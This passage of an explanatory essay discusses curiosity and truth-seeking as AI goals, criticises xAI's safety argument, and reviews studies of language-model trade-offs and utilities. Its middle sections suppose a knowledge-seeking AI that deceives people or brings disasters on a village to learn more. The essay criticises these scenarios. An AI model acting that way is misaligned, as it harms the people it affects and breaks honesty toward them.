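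It also matters that the AI, like Schmidhuber's observers, has limited computing power. An ideal compressor could find the key by trying every possibility, so revealing it would not improve the compression. An information-seeking agent would also have less to gain from the device. If the key were 256 bits long and everything else about the device were known, the agent could learn at most 256 bits, however long the stream was.

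The example also counts against the theory as an account of human fun. Most people would be bored by the third encrypted stream, even though the key saved them as many bits as before. Schmidhuber could answer that people don't record streams of random-looking digits, so they have nothing to compress. But that implies we already find some data more worth having than other data, and compression progress doesn't explain why.

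### Truth-seeking as a design goal

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, it announced that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk argued that this goal would make its AI safe. He said that a maximally curious AI would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people is much more interesting than one without them.

The writer Scott Alexander objected in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies much. An AI might likewise find people fascinating and still keep them in conditions that nobody would choose.

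Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker shows the gap in Musk's argument. Its utility has no term for anyone's joy, so it would protect people only as long as doing so yielded more information than any other use of the same resources. If it could learn 10 bits a day by leaving a village in peace and 15 by subjecting the village to a series of disasters, it would choose the disasters. Musk could reply that free and happy people are the most interesting kind. Perhaps they are, but that is a guess about what the AI would learn from them, and if the guess were wrong, the AI would have no reason to protect their freedom or happiness.

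"Truth-seeking" can also mean that an AI gives honest answers, even unpopular ones. This aim is more modest, and better for users. A knowledge-seeker might lie to people if it could learn more from their reactions. An AI with no interest of its own in the universe could still give reliable medical advice.

### Trade-offs in language models

Researchers have also tried to measure how existing AI systems, such as language models, make trade-offs. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told several models to score as many points as possible in a simple game. In some versions, the highest-scoring option came with a stated penalty of pain, and in others, a lower-scoring option came with a stated reward of pleasure. They varied the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure.

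Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave up points in at least one version once the stated intensity passed a threshold, as an agent with a finite exchange rate would. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. That looks more like lexical priority, although a very high exchange rate would produce the same choices.

All of these models are now old. The pain and pleasure existed only in the wording of the game. Models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who avoid pain and expect others to do the same, so a model could reproduce that pattern without feeling anything. The experiment shows that words about pain affect a model's choices, but it leaves open whether the model has any experience.

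Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences were coherent across a much wider range of outcomes. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then fitted the utilities that best accounted for the answers. Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to its expected utility. The fitted utilities also implied exchange rates, such as GPT-4o trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

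Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in how researchers present a question can greatly alter models' stated preferences. They also argued that a forced choice between two outcomes can create the appearance of a ranking, because the model cannot answer that the two are equally valuable. The surveys about Nozick's machine had the same defect. If a model picks one answer slightly more often when forced to choose, the fitted utilities will turn that slight tendency into a definite exchange rate.

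Better questions could show whether the rates are stable, but not whether joy or understanding matters to the model as it does to a person. Coherence isn't evidence that either does. A spreadsheet that ranks futures by their joy plus twice their understanding satisfies all four conditions from decision theory, but nobody thinks it enjoys anything.
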